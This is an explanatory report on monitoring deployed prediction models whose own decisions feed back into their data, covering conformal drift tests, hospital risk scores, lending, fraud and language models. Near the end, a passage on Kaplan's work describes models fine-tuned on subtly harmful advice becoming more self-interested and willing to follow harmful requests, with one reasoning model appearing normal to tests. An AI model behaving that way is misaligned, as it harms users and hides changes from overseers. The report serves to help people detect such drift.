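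The counterexample has only three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin tosses. The third repeats the second if the first two differ, and is another fair toss if they are equal. Each p-value looks correct on its own, but a gambler who bets on a small third p-value whenever the second is below one half gains 8.3% on average. The gambler's wealth could therefore grow without any departure from the expected behaviour, and the false-alarm limit would fail.

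The correction doesn't affect the paper's experiments, whose cases were independent, but it matters a great deal for feedback. A model can satisfy bag sufficiency if it retrains after every case and treats all past cases alike. Retraining once a month generally breaks this assumption, because the model's current predictions depend on which cases arrived before the last retraining. Giving more weight to recent data also breaks it.

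The WATCH software also departs from the theorem by freezing its reference sample once it starts to adapt, which brings back the risk of false alarms. At that stage, the paper's proof requires either a fresh reference sample for each case or one large enough to match the true distribution of scores.

### When the system chooses its own inputs

The experiments with WATCH created shifts by biased sampling and by altering images. In a feedback loop, the new inputs depend on the model, which depends on earlier data. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this *feedback covariate shift*. In its example, a laboratory trains a model on proteins whose brightness has been measured, then makes the protein that the model rates highest. The training data affect which protein is chosen but not how bright any given protein is.

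The theory applies only where this last condition holds. It holds for a bank that uses a model to choose which past transactions to investigate, because an investigation doesn't change whether a transaction was fraudulent. It doesn't hold for a lender if the interest rates it sets cause defaults.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend the theory to many rounds of choosing and retraining. Given the cases seen so far, in no particular order, they calculate the probability that each of them was the latest. This requires the probability of every possible order:

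P(order) ∝ p(x₁) × p(x₂ | case 1) × p(x₃ | cases 1 and 2) × …

The terms for the outcomes cancel because the relationship between input and outcome never changes. This leaves only the probabilities with which the system chose each input, known as propensities, which a system can supply exactly if it logs them. Weighting each case separately by the ratio of its new probability to its old one is simpler, but *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that this does not explicitly account for the dependence between successive rounds.

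The exact calculation soon becomes impractical, with about 52 million terms for 32 initial cases and five rounds. Prinster and colleagues therefore use only the most recent rounds, which reduces the number of terms to 1,332 when they use two. In simulated protein design, this approximation kept prediction intervals at their target coverage in all five rounds, while a method designed for a single round fell below the target in the middle three. With a neural network and ten rounds, using the latest three or four rounds was enough, although some intervals became infinitely wide and therefore useless.

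These results concern the reliability of prediction intervals. To monitor a feedback loop, a team would feed the same weights into a martingale like WATCH's. WATCH's theorem covers this combination if the weights are exact, the relation between input and outcome is fixed, and the system ignores the order of past cases. An alarm would then mean that something other than the system's own choices had changed the data. The limit on false alarms is unproved if the weights come from only the latest rounds or are estimated by a classifier. Neither paper's main experiments test the combination, so its use in production remains a proposal.

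### Ruling out a fault in the data pipeline

Before attributing a shift to people's reactions, a team should check whether its own pipeline produced it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, from October 2026, shows that the accuracy of a performance estimate can depend on the cause of the shift. Reweighting old cases assumes that the customers themselves changed, so it misjudged a churn model's F1 score after a failed database join. A method that assumes only the recorded values changed was off by 0.05 after the failed join and by 0.41 after a real change in behaviour. When both happened together, each method did worse than assuming that performance had not changed.

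The paper proposes recreating both changes on old cases with known labels. Suppose 60% of customers' ages are now missing. The team deletes ages at random from the old data until 60% are missing there too, and fills the gaps as the pipeline does. It then reweights the cases using features the fault did not affect, runs the model and scores the results. Repeating the test without deleting ages estimates how much a repair would improve the model's performance.

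This assumes that the team has identified each fault and logged enough data to recreate it. It also assumes that the unaffected features capture the change in customers, so that people who share those features still have the same mix of other features and outcomes.

The researchers tested the method on real datasets with simulated faults. For missing values in 12 benchmark datasets, the method's average error in the estimated F1 score was 0.026, compared with 0.040 for reweighting alone and 0.048 for assuming no change. On loan defaults, however, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error in F1.

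A simulated 12-week deployment of the churn model, with labels arriving 37 days late, shows what the tests add to ordinary alerts. In week 6, a failed join affected many customers, but repairing it would have gained little. A wrong payment code did more damage. In week 8, performance fell sharply as the observed churn rate almost doubled. The method missed this fall, which also occurred without the simulated faults, and the researchers did not establish its cause.

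A model can change who its customers are, which reweighting the data may account for. It can also change how similar customers behave, which violates the assumption that outcomes for similar customers stay the same. Because the model can cause either kind of shift, the tests can rule out the data pipeline as the cause, but not the model.

### Two explanations for the same records

Rodemann and colleagues describe job centres that use risk scores to allocate scarce training places, on the assumption that people at high risk of long-term unemployment benefit most. If the training works, a high score lowers a person's risk of long-term unemployment by helping them get a place.

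Suppose a job centre records these rates of long-term unemployment for three groups of 1,000 people each. It launches a model, then retrains it on the first year's results.

| Group | Rate before launch | First version: prediction | First version: rate | Second version: prediction | Second version: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 16.25% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 32.5% |
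| C | 60% | 60% | 45% | 45% | 48.75% |

One explanation is that the training works and the labour market never changed. In that case, each group's unemployment rate is its original rate minus a quarter of its predicted risk. The second version of the model predicted lower risks, so fewer people got training and unemployment rose again.

The other explanation is that the scores had no effect and the labour market improved, cutting every group's risk by a quarter in the first year, then weakened, leaving second-year risks 18.75% below their original level. This would produce exactly the same figures, as would many mixtures of the two explanations, such as a training effect less than half as large combined with a smaller improvement in the labour market.

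An input monitor would detect no shift, because the same kinds of people arrive each year. WATCH would diagnose a concept shift under either explanation. Predicting from predictions would not settle the cause either. Each group has now received two different predictions, so a second model fitted to both years would estimate that raising a prediction by ten points lowers unemployment by 2.5 points, but this estimate assumes that the labour market did not change.

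The cause matters in deciding whether to withdraw the model, because withdrawing it would add 225 people to the long-term unemployed if the training works, but none if the labour market explains the whole shift.

Further records might help if they came from outside this pattern. Enrolment lists could show that high scores never led to extra training places, which would rule out the first explanation. Records from a nearby job centre that had not yet started using the model would show how the labour market had changed. If training places depended on a cut-off score, analysts could compare people on either side of it. But if every centre started using the model on the same day and training places rose smoothly with the score, another ten years of the same data would still be consistent with both explanations.

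## Tracking accuracy when predictions change the outcomes

A hospital's risk score can look less accurate than it is when doctors act on it. If a patient heading for septic shock gets a high score and a doctor responds with antibiotics that prevent the shock, the record shows a false alarm.

Many papers call this the problem of *confounding medical interventions*. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, prefer *interfering medical interventions*, because the prediction changes the treatment, which changes the outcome, rather than strictly confounding the relation between the two.

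### How large the distortion can be

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the problem with a published model that uses health records to predict when hospital patients will deteriorate. They took patients whom the model had flagged but nobody had treated, and pretended that doctors had treated some of them. If one of those patients had deteriorated, the simulation deleted that event from the record with a set probability, as if the treatment had worked. The predictions stayed the same.

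On the original records, the model had an AUROC of 0.86, meaning it had an 86% chance of giving a patient who had the event a higher score than one who didn't. As the simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective, the AUROC fell to 0.24, well below the 0.5 of random guessing, because most of the events left on record were ones the model had missed. Ansari and colleagues warn that a hospital could respond by updating or even abandoning a model that works.

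Updating a model on these altered records is also risky. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston, in which retraining a deployed model could help at first and then make it worse.

The same problem makes real validation studies hard to interpret. According to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a widely used sepsis model had an AUROC of only 0.63 in 38,455 hospitalisations, and 12% of its positive predictions were correct. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) point out in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a poor result after deployment may mean that a model doesn't work well in new hospitals, or that doctors used it to prevent the events it predicted.

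### Correcting the recorded accuracy

A fair test would compare each prediction with what would have happened without the model. Nobody can observe that for an individual patient, but Ansari and colleagues show that a hospital can correct its accuracy figures if it knows how many events the model prevented in total. They estimate this from the change in treatment and the effect of treatment on outcomes:

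E = (effect on patients treated now × share treated now) − (effect on patients treated before launch × share treated then),

where E is the model's effect on the event rate.

Suppose 8% of a hospital's patients have the event. Since the model's launch, the share of patients treated has risen from 20% to 36%, and treatment lowers the risk of those who receive it by 25 percentage points. E is then −25 × 0.36 + 25 × 0.20 = −4 points, so 12% of patients would have had the event without the model.

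The next step assumes that the model changes treatment only through its alerts, so all the prevented events were among patients with alerts. Of 1,000 patients, 200 had an alert, and 40 of these had the event. Another 40 events occurred among the 800 patients without an alert. The model prevented 40 more events, so 80 of the 200 alerts were correct, and the alerts identified 80 of the 120 patients who would have had the event without the model.

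In the table, D stands for the event and A for an alert.

| Measure | Corrected formula | Recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | P(D) − E | 8% | 12% |
| Positive predictive value (share of alerts that are right) | P(D given A) − E/P(A) | 20% | 40% |
| Sensitivity (share of events with an alert) | 1 − P(D and no A)/(P(D) − E) | 50% | 67% |
| Specificity (share of patients without the event who had no alert) | P(no D and no A)/(1 − P(D) + E) | 83% | 86% |
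| Negative predictive value (share of patients without an alert who had no event) | No correction needed | 95% | 95% |

Repeating the calculation at every possible alert threshold gives a corrected AUROC.

Ansari and colleagues tested the formulas on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated doctors. The model's true performance never changed, but when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40% and the recorded positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values.

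If nothing except the model has changed, a simpler method is to use the event rate from before the launch as the rate without the model. Ordinary drift makes this unreliable. If the rate was 14% before the launch and a mild winter would have lowered it to 12% anyway, this method would put the positive predictive value at 50% instead of 40%.

The full method can also handle a new blood test that is introduced at the same time as the model and leads to more treatment. It treats the model and the blood test as one combined change, and takes the event rate of patients without alerts from records from before the launch. It must therefore assume again that these patients' risk has not drifted.

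### Where the correction can fail

The effect of treatment is the hardest number to obtain. Doctors tend to treat the patients who look sickest, so simply comparing treated and untreated patients can make a good treatment appear useless. Analysts adjust for recorded differences, but they can't test whether doctors also acted on something unrecorded. For example, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports on TREWS, a sepsis alert system, in a study of 6,877 patients at five hospitals. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors confirmed an alert within three hours. The study did not randomise how doctors responded, so other differences between the patients may explain part of this.

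An error in the treatment effect carries over into the corrected accuracy. For the positive predictive value, the size of the error is

error in the treatment effect × (increase in share treated / share with alerts).

In the hospital example the ratio is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8, so a team that estimated the treatment effect at 20 points instead of 25 would get a predictive value of 36% instead of 40%. The simulation by Ansari and colleagues could not show how serious this problem is in practice, because the simulated doctors ignored information that the model lacked.

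Ansari and colleagues add that the error almost disappears if an intensive care unit is always full, since the model can then change who gets a bed but not how many people do. But a patient with an alert may then get a bed that would otherwise have gone to a patient without an alert, which would break the assumption that the model affects only patients with alerts.

A randomised trial of the treatment could measure its effect without withholding the score from anyone. Another option is to compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) warns that this comparison is no longer justified if the model updates itself from earlier patients' data, because later predictions and treatments then depend on earlier ones. Ansari and colleagues think a hospital often needs to estimate the treatment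 effect only once, but it should still check from time to time that the treatment works as well as before.

The hospital must also know which patients were actually treated. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that doctors may modify a model's recommendation and that patients may not receive the treatment their doctors intended. The log should therefore have separate fields for whether the doctor used the model, what the doctor decided and what the patient received.

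The formulas cover only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient or hospital stay, so they would not suit the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient repeatedly. They can also give wrong results if doctors see the risk score itself and react to it when there is no alert.

### Harmful models that look accurate

The distortion can also make a harmful model look good. In a hypothetical example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a medical centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, so it treats only those whom a model predicts will survive six months. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they get the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

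Suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour, and everyone received radiotherapy before the launch.

| | Six-month survival before launch | Six-month survival after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| All patients | 55% | 45% |
| Model's AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The model appears to have improved because its use made the two groups' outcomes more different. The correction of Ansari and colleagues also works here, with the opposite sign. After the launch, 80% of the patients predicted to die within six months did so. Using the model raised the overall death rate by 10 percentage points, and the model flagged half the patients, so the corrected figure is 80% − 10%/50% = 60%. This was the death rate of these patients when they still received radiotherapy.

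A rising AUROC can also indicate that patients have benefited. If a centre that had given nobody radiotherapy began giving it to patients with a good prognosis, a rise would mean that these patients now lived longer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove results of this kind for a simple case in which the model uses one binary feature and doctors previously treated everyone or no one.

They also prove that if a model is calibrated on the records from both before and after deployment, it either changed no treatment or changed it only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the event. A hospital that uses a score to prevent events should therefore expect the score to become miscalibrated on its raw records.

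Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that hospitals should focus on changes in treatment and in patients' health, preferably in a trial that randomly assigns which caregivers get the model. Such a trial would show whether the model helps, but not whether its predictions are still accurate. Ansari and colleagues note that patients may not benefit from an accurate model because doctors ignore it or no effective treatment exists.

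### Monitoring only the untreated patients

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, whose first author is also Jean Feng, instead monitors only the untreated patients, whose outcomes the extra treatment has not changed. Although these patients are mostly at low risk, the paper shows that the approach can still work if the monitor checks calibration instead of average accuracy.

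Suppose 500 patients have a 10% risk and 500 have a 40% risk, and the model predicts both correctly. Doctors treat none of the low-risk patients. They treat 20% of the high-risk patients at first, then 80% as they come to trust the score more. The event rate among untreated patients falls from 23% to 15%, although the model is as accurate as before. In the paper's simulation, a chart of the overall error rate produced many false alarms when doctors' trust changed. A monitor that compares patients with the same predicted risk avoids this, because the event rates among untreated patients in the example remain 10% and 40%.

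This comparison is valid if at least one of two conditions holds:

- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same predicted risk, the doctor's decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. This would be true if doctors decided only on the basis of the score. If they also use other recorded facts, the monitor can take these into account.
- **Time-constant selection bias.** Doctors may use unrecorded information, but the resulting bias stays the same. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 30% really have that risk, but only 22% of the untreated ones have the event, because doctors notice and treat the sickest. If the untreated rate later rises to 32% and the gap is still eight points, the risk for all such patients has risen from 30% to 40%. The monitor gets the level wrong but the change right.

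The records can't confirm either condition. The bias might stay constant if doctors first make their own decision and the score can only lead them to add treatments, although the paper's proof needs further assumptions. The bias would probably change if doctors came to distrust the model and relied more on their own impressions. In the worst simulated case, this happened just as the model began to fail, and the monitor's chance of detecting the failure fell by 30%.

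### The score-based CUSUM chart

The paper's monitor is a version of the CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations. For a common type of risk model, logistic regression, its value after patient t is

C(t) = max over s of ‖Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) zᵢ‖, summed from patient s to patient t,

where yᵢ is 1 if untreated patient i had the event and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the probability expected if nothing has changed, and zᵢ contains the predicted risk and any other factors the team wants to check. If ten untreated patients each have a 20% risk and five have the event, the sum of yᵢ − pᵢ is three. The chart tries every starting point s because nobody knows when a change began. "Score-based" refers to the statistical term for the slope of a log-likelihood, not to the risk score.

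The control limit also changes over time. The method repeatedly simulates outcomes for the untreated patients who have arrived, as if nothing had changed, and sets the limit so that the simulated charts exceed it only as often as the team allows. If doctors start treating more high-risk patients, the limit adjusts to the new mix. The method needs initial data from before any change. In simulations with too little of this data, false alarms exceeded the 10% target.

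The chart can also monitor a model that is repeatedly retrained, provided the team uses different patients for retraining and monitoring. Retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients after a large simulated shift. After a smaller one, the chart raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, because retraining had often corrected the model before enough evidence accumulated for an alarm.

### How trust in the model delays an alarm

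The paper simulated three levels of trust in the predictions. At the first, doctors ignored them. At the second, doctors treated 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30%, 70% of those with a predicted risk of 70%, and so on. At the third, they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below that.

Doctors' trust in the model had little effect on the detection delay, and may have shortened it, when the errors were equally large among low-risk and high-risk patients. When the errors were concentrated among high-risk patients, more trust meant a much longer delay. If doctors treat 70% of 1,000 high-risk patients, the monitor can still use the other 300, but if they treat 99%, it can use only ten. A hospital that expects problems among its high-risk patients will therefore need other data, perhaps from randomly withholding the score where this is ethical.

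For some conditions, treatment decisions hide the true outcomes of the patients for whom a prediction matters most. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studied patients after cardiac arrest and asked experts to estimate how the uncertain cases would have turned out. Models that performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes predicted very different chances of recovery for the uncertain cases. The experts' estimates can reveal such disagreements, but they can't establish which model is right because the estimates may also be wrong.

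### Nausea after surgery during COVID-19

The researchers tested the score-based chart on real data from 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on records from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery. They counted patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated and monitored the rest from mid-December 2019, with a 20% false-alarm rate.

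The chart raised an alarm in late 2020, but the plotted value had been rising since May. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health. The alarm could not show which of these caused the rise.

A version of the model that retrained after every ten patients remained calibrated during the monitored period, which began in October 2020. Its AUROC had fallen to 0.59 early in the pandemic and recovered to 0.63.

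The evaluation replayed old records, so no doctor had acted on the model's predictions. It shows that the chart can detect ordinary drift when doctors treat some patients, but it doesn't test the chart on a real feedback loop.

The method also assumes that outcomes arrive immediately. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. The earlier outcome needs the same correction because treatment can alter it too.

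### Three criteria and two sources of data

Feng and colleagues compare several monitors for a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The doctor can schedule a follow-up appointment after five days or discharge the patient without one. The model predicts the risk under each option, and the team can monitor any of three criteria:

- **Average predictive values.** The shares of positive and negative predictions that are right must stay above set limits.
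- **Predictive values in subgroups.** The same must hold within chosen groups of patients.
- **No over-confidence.** In every subgroup, the predicted risk must not be more extreme than the true rate, apart from a small tolerance. A prediction of 80% fails if the true rate is 70%, but a prediction of 60% passes.

For each criterion, the team can use ordinary records, in which doctors choose who gets an appointment, or randomise the appointments.

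To monitor predictive values, Feng and colleagues use *inverse propensity weighting*. Each patient counts in inverse proportion to the probability of the treatment they received. Suppose the model predicts that 200 patients will be readmitted if they get no appointment:

| Patients | True risk without an appointment | Share without an appointment | Observed readmissions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
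| 100 very frail | 80% | 10% | 8 of 10 | 10 |
| 100 less frail | 50% | 50% | 25 of 50 | 2 |

The unweighted rate is 33/60 = 55%. The weighted rate is (8 × 10 + 25 × 2)/200 = 65%, which is the true average for all 200 patients.

The weights work only if some patients of every kind go without an appointment, a condition called overlap. They also make the result depend heavily on a few people, since each very frail patient in the example counts as ten. With ordinary records, the team must first run the model for a while without monitoring it to learn how doctors assign appointments. It must also assume that doctors have no unrecorded reasons for their decisions, and check whether they change how they assign appointments.

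The over-confidence criterion needs no weights because it compares each patient's predicted risk under the chosen option with the outcome. It therefore doesn't need overlap to limit false alarms, or a period for learning doctors' habits. It still relies on doctors having no unrecorded reasons for their choices, unless appointments are randomised.

### Which monitor was fastest

Feng and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 10% and simulated 12 kinds of change in patients' risk, each occurring at time 500 in a run of 4,000 time points. The change could affect patients with or without an appointment, involve everyone or only a subgroup, and alter the risk by 10 or 20 percentage points.

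A monitor of average predictive values that ignored the effects of treatment was the fastest when the change affected every patient, but among the slowest in other cases. Its speed was partly accidental, because follow-up appointments prevented readmissions and so lowered the recorded positive predictive value when the model was launched. A further fall then soon triggered the alarm. A team using this monitor could not tell how much of the fall came from the model's success.

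The over-confidence criterion was consistently the most powerful of the corrected monitors, and its lead was greatest when the change was small or affected few patients. It is the strictest of the three, and it avoids the large weights that make the other statistics noisy. But its alarms are harder to interpret, because they may mean only that the model was miscalibrated in some small group from the beginning.

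In the simulation, randomised data sped up detection when the risk changed for patients with an appointment, but slowed it down when the risk changed for patients without one. Doctors gave most patients no appointment, so ordinary records contained more of those patients than the randomised data did. Randomisation helped more with the two criteria that use weights, because it made the weights less extreme.

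The randomisation also departed less from usual practice than a coin toss would have. When the model predicted that an appointment would cut a patient's risk by 50 points, doctors gave one 95% of the time in the ordinary records, compared with 73% in the simulated experiment.

Feng and colleagues conclude that monitoring over-confidence with ordinary records would be a reasonable choice for this model. The simulated doctors had no unrecorded reasons for their decisions, so the results don't show how much such reasons would harm the monitor. Feng and colleagues also list other ways the model could distort its own evaluation. For example, a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the model once classified that patient as high-risk, which would make the prediction look correct.

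### Objections to the earlier methods

Ansari and colleagues object that both of Feng's methods test whether performance has changed but don't estimate how good it now is. This limits their use for a team that has to choose a new alert threshold, though it may not matter to one that only needs to know when to start an investigation.

Another objection is that the score-based chart works less well as doctors' trust increases, which is when the distortion is worst. The simulations support this objection only if the model's errors are concentrated among high-risk patients.

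They object that the method for monitoring predictive values covers only treatments that were not in use before the model. The objection arises because the two methods judge predictions against different outcomes. Feng and colleagues use the outcome a patient would have under a given treatment, while Ansari and colleagues use the outcome the patient would have without the model, when some patients would have been treated anyway.

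Suppose a patient's risk is 30% untreated and 14% treated, and doctors used to treat half of such patients. A model trained on those records will predict 22%, which is correct under ordinary care but too low for a patient who gets no treatment. The team should decide which of these risks the model is meant to predict before choosing a method.

Another proposal is to include the treatment among the model's inputs. Ansari and colleagues object that ordinary prediction models often associate treatment with higher risk, because sicker patients receive more of it. The model would then predict a higher risk for a treated patient even though the treatment had lowered that patient's actual risk.

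The proposed method needs an accurate estimate of the treatment effect. Unless that estimate comes from a randomised trial, the method relies on the same assumption that limits the others, that doctors have no unrecorded reasons for treating one patient and not another.

### Credit, fraud and policing

None of these papers tests its method outside medicine, but the reasoning applies in other fields if the team first works out whether a decision changes the outcome or only determines who sees it.

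A high interest rate can cause the default that a model predicted, so a lender's records may overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose a lender charges a higher rate to the 20% of borrowers whom its model flags, and 18% of them default. If the higher rate raises their risk by five percentage points, only 13% would have defaulted without it, so the model's corrected predictive value is 13%. The higher rate also adds one point (5% × 0.20) to the default rate across all borrowers.

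Accuracy is harder to track for refused applicants, because they have no loan to repay. If a computer makes every decision from recorded data, there are no unrecorded reasons for refusal, so the lender meets the condition that is hardest to establish in a hospital. But if the computer always refuses certain applicants, the overlap condition fails, and the lender cannot use weighting to find out whether they would have repaid. Gower-Winter and Krempl add that if the outcome of interest is insolvency, a refusal may itself cause it by leaving the applicant without funds.

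Investigating a past transaction usually reveals whether it was fraudulent without changing the outcome. But if the model's score determines which transactions are investigated, the records will underrepresent the fraud it misses. Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*, which arises when a test result determines which patients get the definitive examination. Suppose a bank investigates every transaction above a certain score and finds 900 frauds. It also checks a random 1% of the other 100,000 transactions and finds five. Scaling up those five suggests that the model missed about 500 frauds, so its sensitivity is about 900/1,400, or 64%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be more than 99%. With only five cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 85%, so the bank should check a larger sample. If the bank blocks suspicious payments before they go through,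 it may never learn whether they were fraudulent unless it lets a few through at random.

When a forecast sends police to a district, their patrols can both discover crimes and deter them. Discovery makes a forecast of high crime look more accurate, while deterrence makes it look less accurate. Weighting by the probability of a patrol can correct for discovery, as in the urn model, but correcting for deterrence requires an estimate of how many crimes a patrol prevents. Suppose officers record ten burglaries a month in a heavily patrolled district. They may have discovered every burglary, or only half of 20, or patrols may have prevented another ten. Victims' reports can help distinguish these possibilities if victims are equally willing to report crimes in every district.

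## Monitoring language models whose text comes back to them

Most chatbot answers have no recorded outcome, such as a loan repayment or hospital readmission, that would show whether they were right. A team monitoring a language model therefore works mainly with the text users write, the text the model retrieves and the answers it gives. Some of the incoming text is the model's own earlier output, and some is human writing influenced by that output.

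### Five routes back to the model

The delays below are rough and follow from how each route works.

| Route | Delay | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation context and stored memory | Seconds within a chat, months through memory | Which parts of a prompt came from earlier answers or memories |
| Documents the model wrote and later retrieves | Days or weeks, until a search tool finds them | Source and date of each retrieved passage |
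| Users who adapt their prompts | Weeks of repeated use | Prompt length and wording, by how long the user has been a customer |
| Ratings used in training | Until the next update | The model version that each rating refers to |
| Public text in later training sets | Months or years | Origin and date of each training document |

A language model's text comes back to it fastest through conversation context, because a chatbot receives its earlier answers again with each new message. This can make its answers more alike or less alike. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, fed each answer from two small models into the next prompt, with the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero. Compared with repeating the same prompt, this raised the average word overlap between answers from 0.89 to 0.97 for gpt-4o-mini but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.91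 for llama3.1-8b.

Over months, a chatbot's memory and its users' habits may matter more. Yao (2026) argues in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* that a chatbot's guesses about a user stay in the context and become the basis for later guesses, so the user's latest message gradually loses influence. Yao also argues that users write shorter prompts over time because the system fills in the rest, but offers no data for either claim. A team could check the second claim by comparing the prompt lengths of long-standing and new users in the same week, although people who stay for months may have written differently from the start.

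Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose a direct measure of how much a response shapes the next prompt. They sort messages into a few kinds and calculate

1 − H(next prompt | last prompt, response) / H(next prompt | last prompt),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If the last prompt leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the next one, and also knowing the response reduces this to 1.8, the response contributes 10%. When they replaced each response with one from another turn, the measured contribution fell by 87% to 92%, so the measure does depend on which response the user saw. But it needs long conversations, and it doesn't establish cause. All 58 of the human–chatbot conversations came from one author, and nobody has yet tested whether the measure detects a feedback loop in production.

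### When a model retrieves its own answers

Many chatbots search for documents and base their answers on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens when those documents include the model's own writing. In each round, a model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages. It then expanded one or more of its answers into articles, which either replaced some of the pages or were added to the set. They counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same items, such as the same video games. If a question didn't call for a list of items, they counted it as collapsed when the two answers in every sampled pair were paraphrases of each other.

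Of 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6% ended in collapse. A single article written by the model was often enough to cause it. Among 101 questions that asked for a list, 3% had collapsed at the start, 23% after one of the model's articles had replaced a page, and 29% after its articles had replaced every page. In a control run without the model's articles, the answers varied only as much as random sampling would explain.

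One reason is that the models cited their own articles more often than the number of articles would predict. A team can monitor this as

(observed share of citations − expected share) / expected share.

If a fifth of the retrieved documents are the model's own and they receive 30% of the citations, the excess is 50%.

The simulations probably exaggerate the speed of collapse, because nobody else publishes anything while they run. Two of the three designs also guarantee that the model receives its own articles. In the third, the articles competed with the original pages in a search, and about three-quarters of questions still collapsed.

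### What to measure in free text

| Measure | How to calculate it | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Share of prompts on each of a fixed list of topics | News, holidays, new customers |
| Embeddings | Two-sample test on the vectors that one unchanging model computes from the texts | New languages, longer documents |
| Refusal and agreement rates | People or an unchanging judge model label a random sample of answers | Riskier questions |
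| Repeated phrases | Share of answers containing a phrase, compared with before launch | New system instructions |
| Fixed test prompts | The same prompts, rerun on a schedule | Provider updates, sampling noise |
| Traceable inputs | Share of incoming text that matches logged outputs | Users quoting an answer to ask about it |

Fixed test prompts are most useful alongside live traffic. Suppose a chatbot agrees with its users more often than it did last month. If it also agrees more often on the fixed prompts, the model itself has probably changed. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely the users, their stored memories or the retrieved documents. The team can then rerun the fixed prompts with live retrieval switched on, or with a copy of a long-standing user's memory, to see which of these reproduces the change.

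*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and suggests including "canary" items with a known expected pattern. Regular reruns are also needed because a provider may not announce a change.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how to measure what a set of test prompts can detect. A monitoring team compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then tests models it has deliberately altered by known amounts. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The models became more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but a single score averaged over all the prompts would have missed this. One model, which reasons before it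 answers, gave answers that looked normal even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, but when reasoning was switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A team should therefore report each kind of behaviour separately and run the prompts both with and without reasoning.

The share of traceable inputs is easy to calculate for text that users paste back unchanged, since the team can search its own logs for long matching runs of words. Paraphrased text and text from other companies' models require an AI detector, and detectors make errors in both directions. The standard correction is

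true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

If a detector flags 8% of retrieved pages, and it wrongly flags 5% of human-written pages and catches 80% of AI-written ones, the true share of AI-written pages is (8 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 4%.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million web pages collected between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimated false positives largely from pages collected before 2022, when there was very little AI-written text. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and since early 2025 the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites and 27.5% on the least connected ones, so a chatbot's exposure depends on which sites it searches.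 Detector errors also vary by language. On a multilingual benchmark, one detector caught only 15% of the AI-written texts that were not in English.

### Ruling out sampling noise and provider updates

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. When Nicholson repeated prompts 20 or 30 times at that setting, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b.

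This noise can look like a change in the model. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, had a model rank ten solutions to each of a set of arithmetic problems, then sent 100 identical requests again the next day. Only 78% of the rankings were exactly the same. To find out whether the model had changed overnight, they sent the 100 requests five times on each of two days and compared every pair of runs:

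| Experiment | Median agreement, same day | Median agreement, different days |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | 80.5% | 80.0% |
| Five further days | 81.5% | 81.0% |

Same-day agreement was between 74% and 88% at four providers, and none of them showed more disagreement between days than within a single day. A monitor that required identical answers would therefore have raised an alarm every time.

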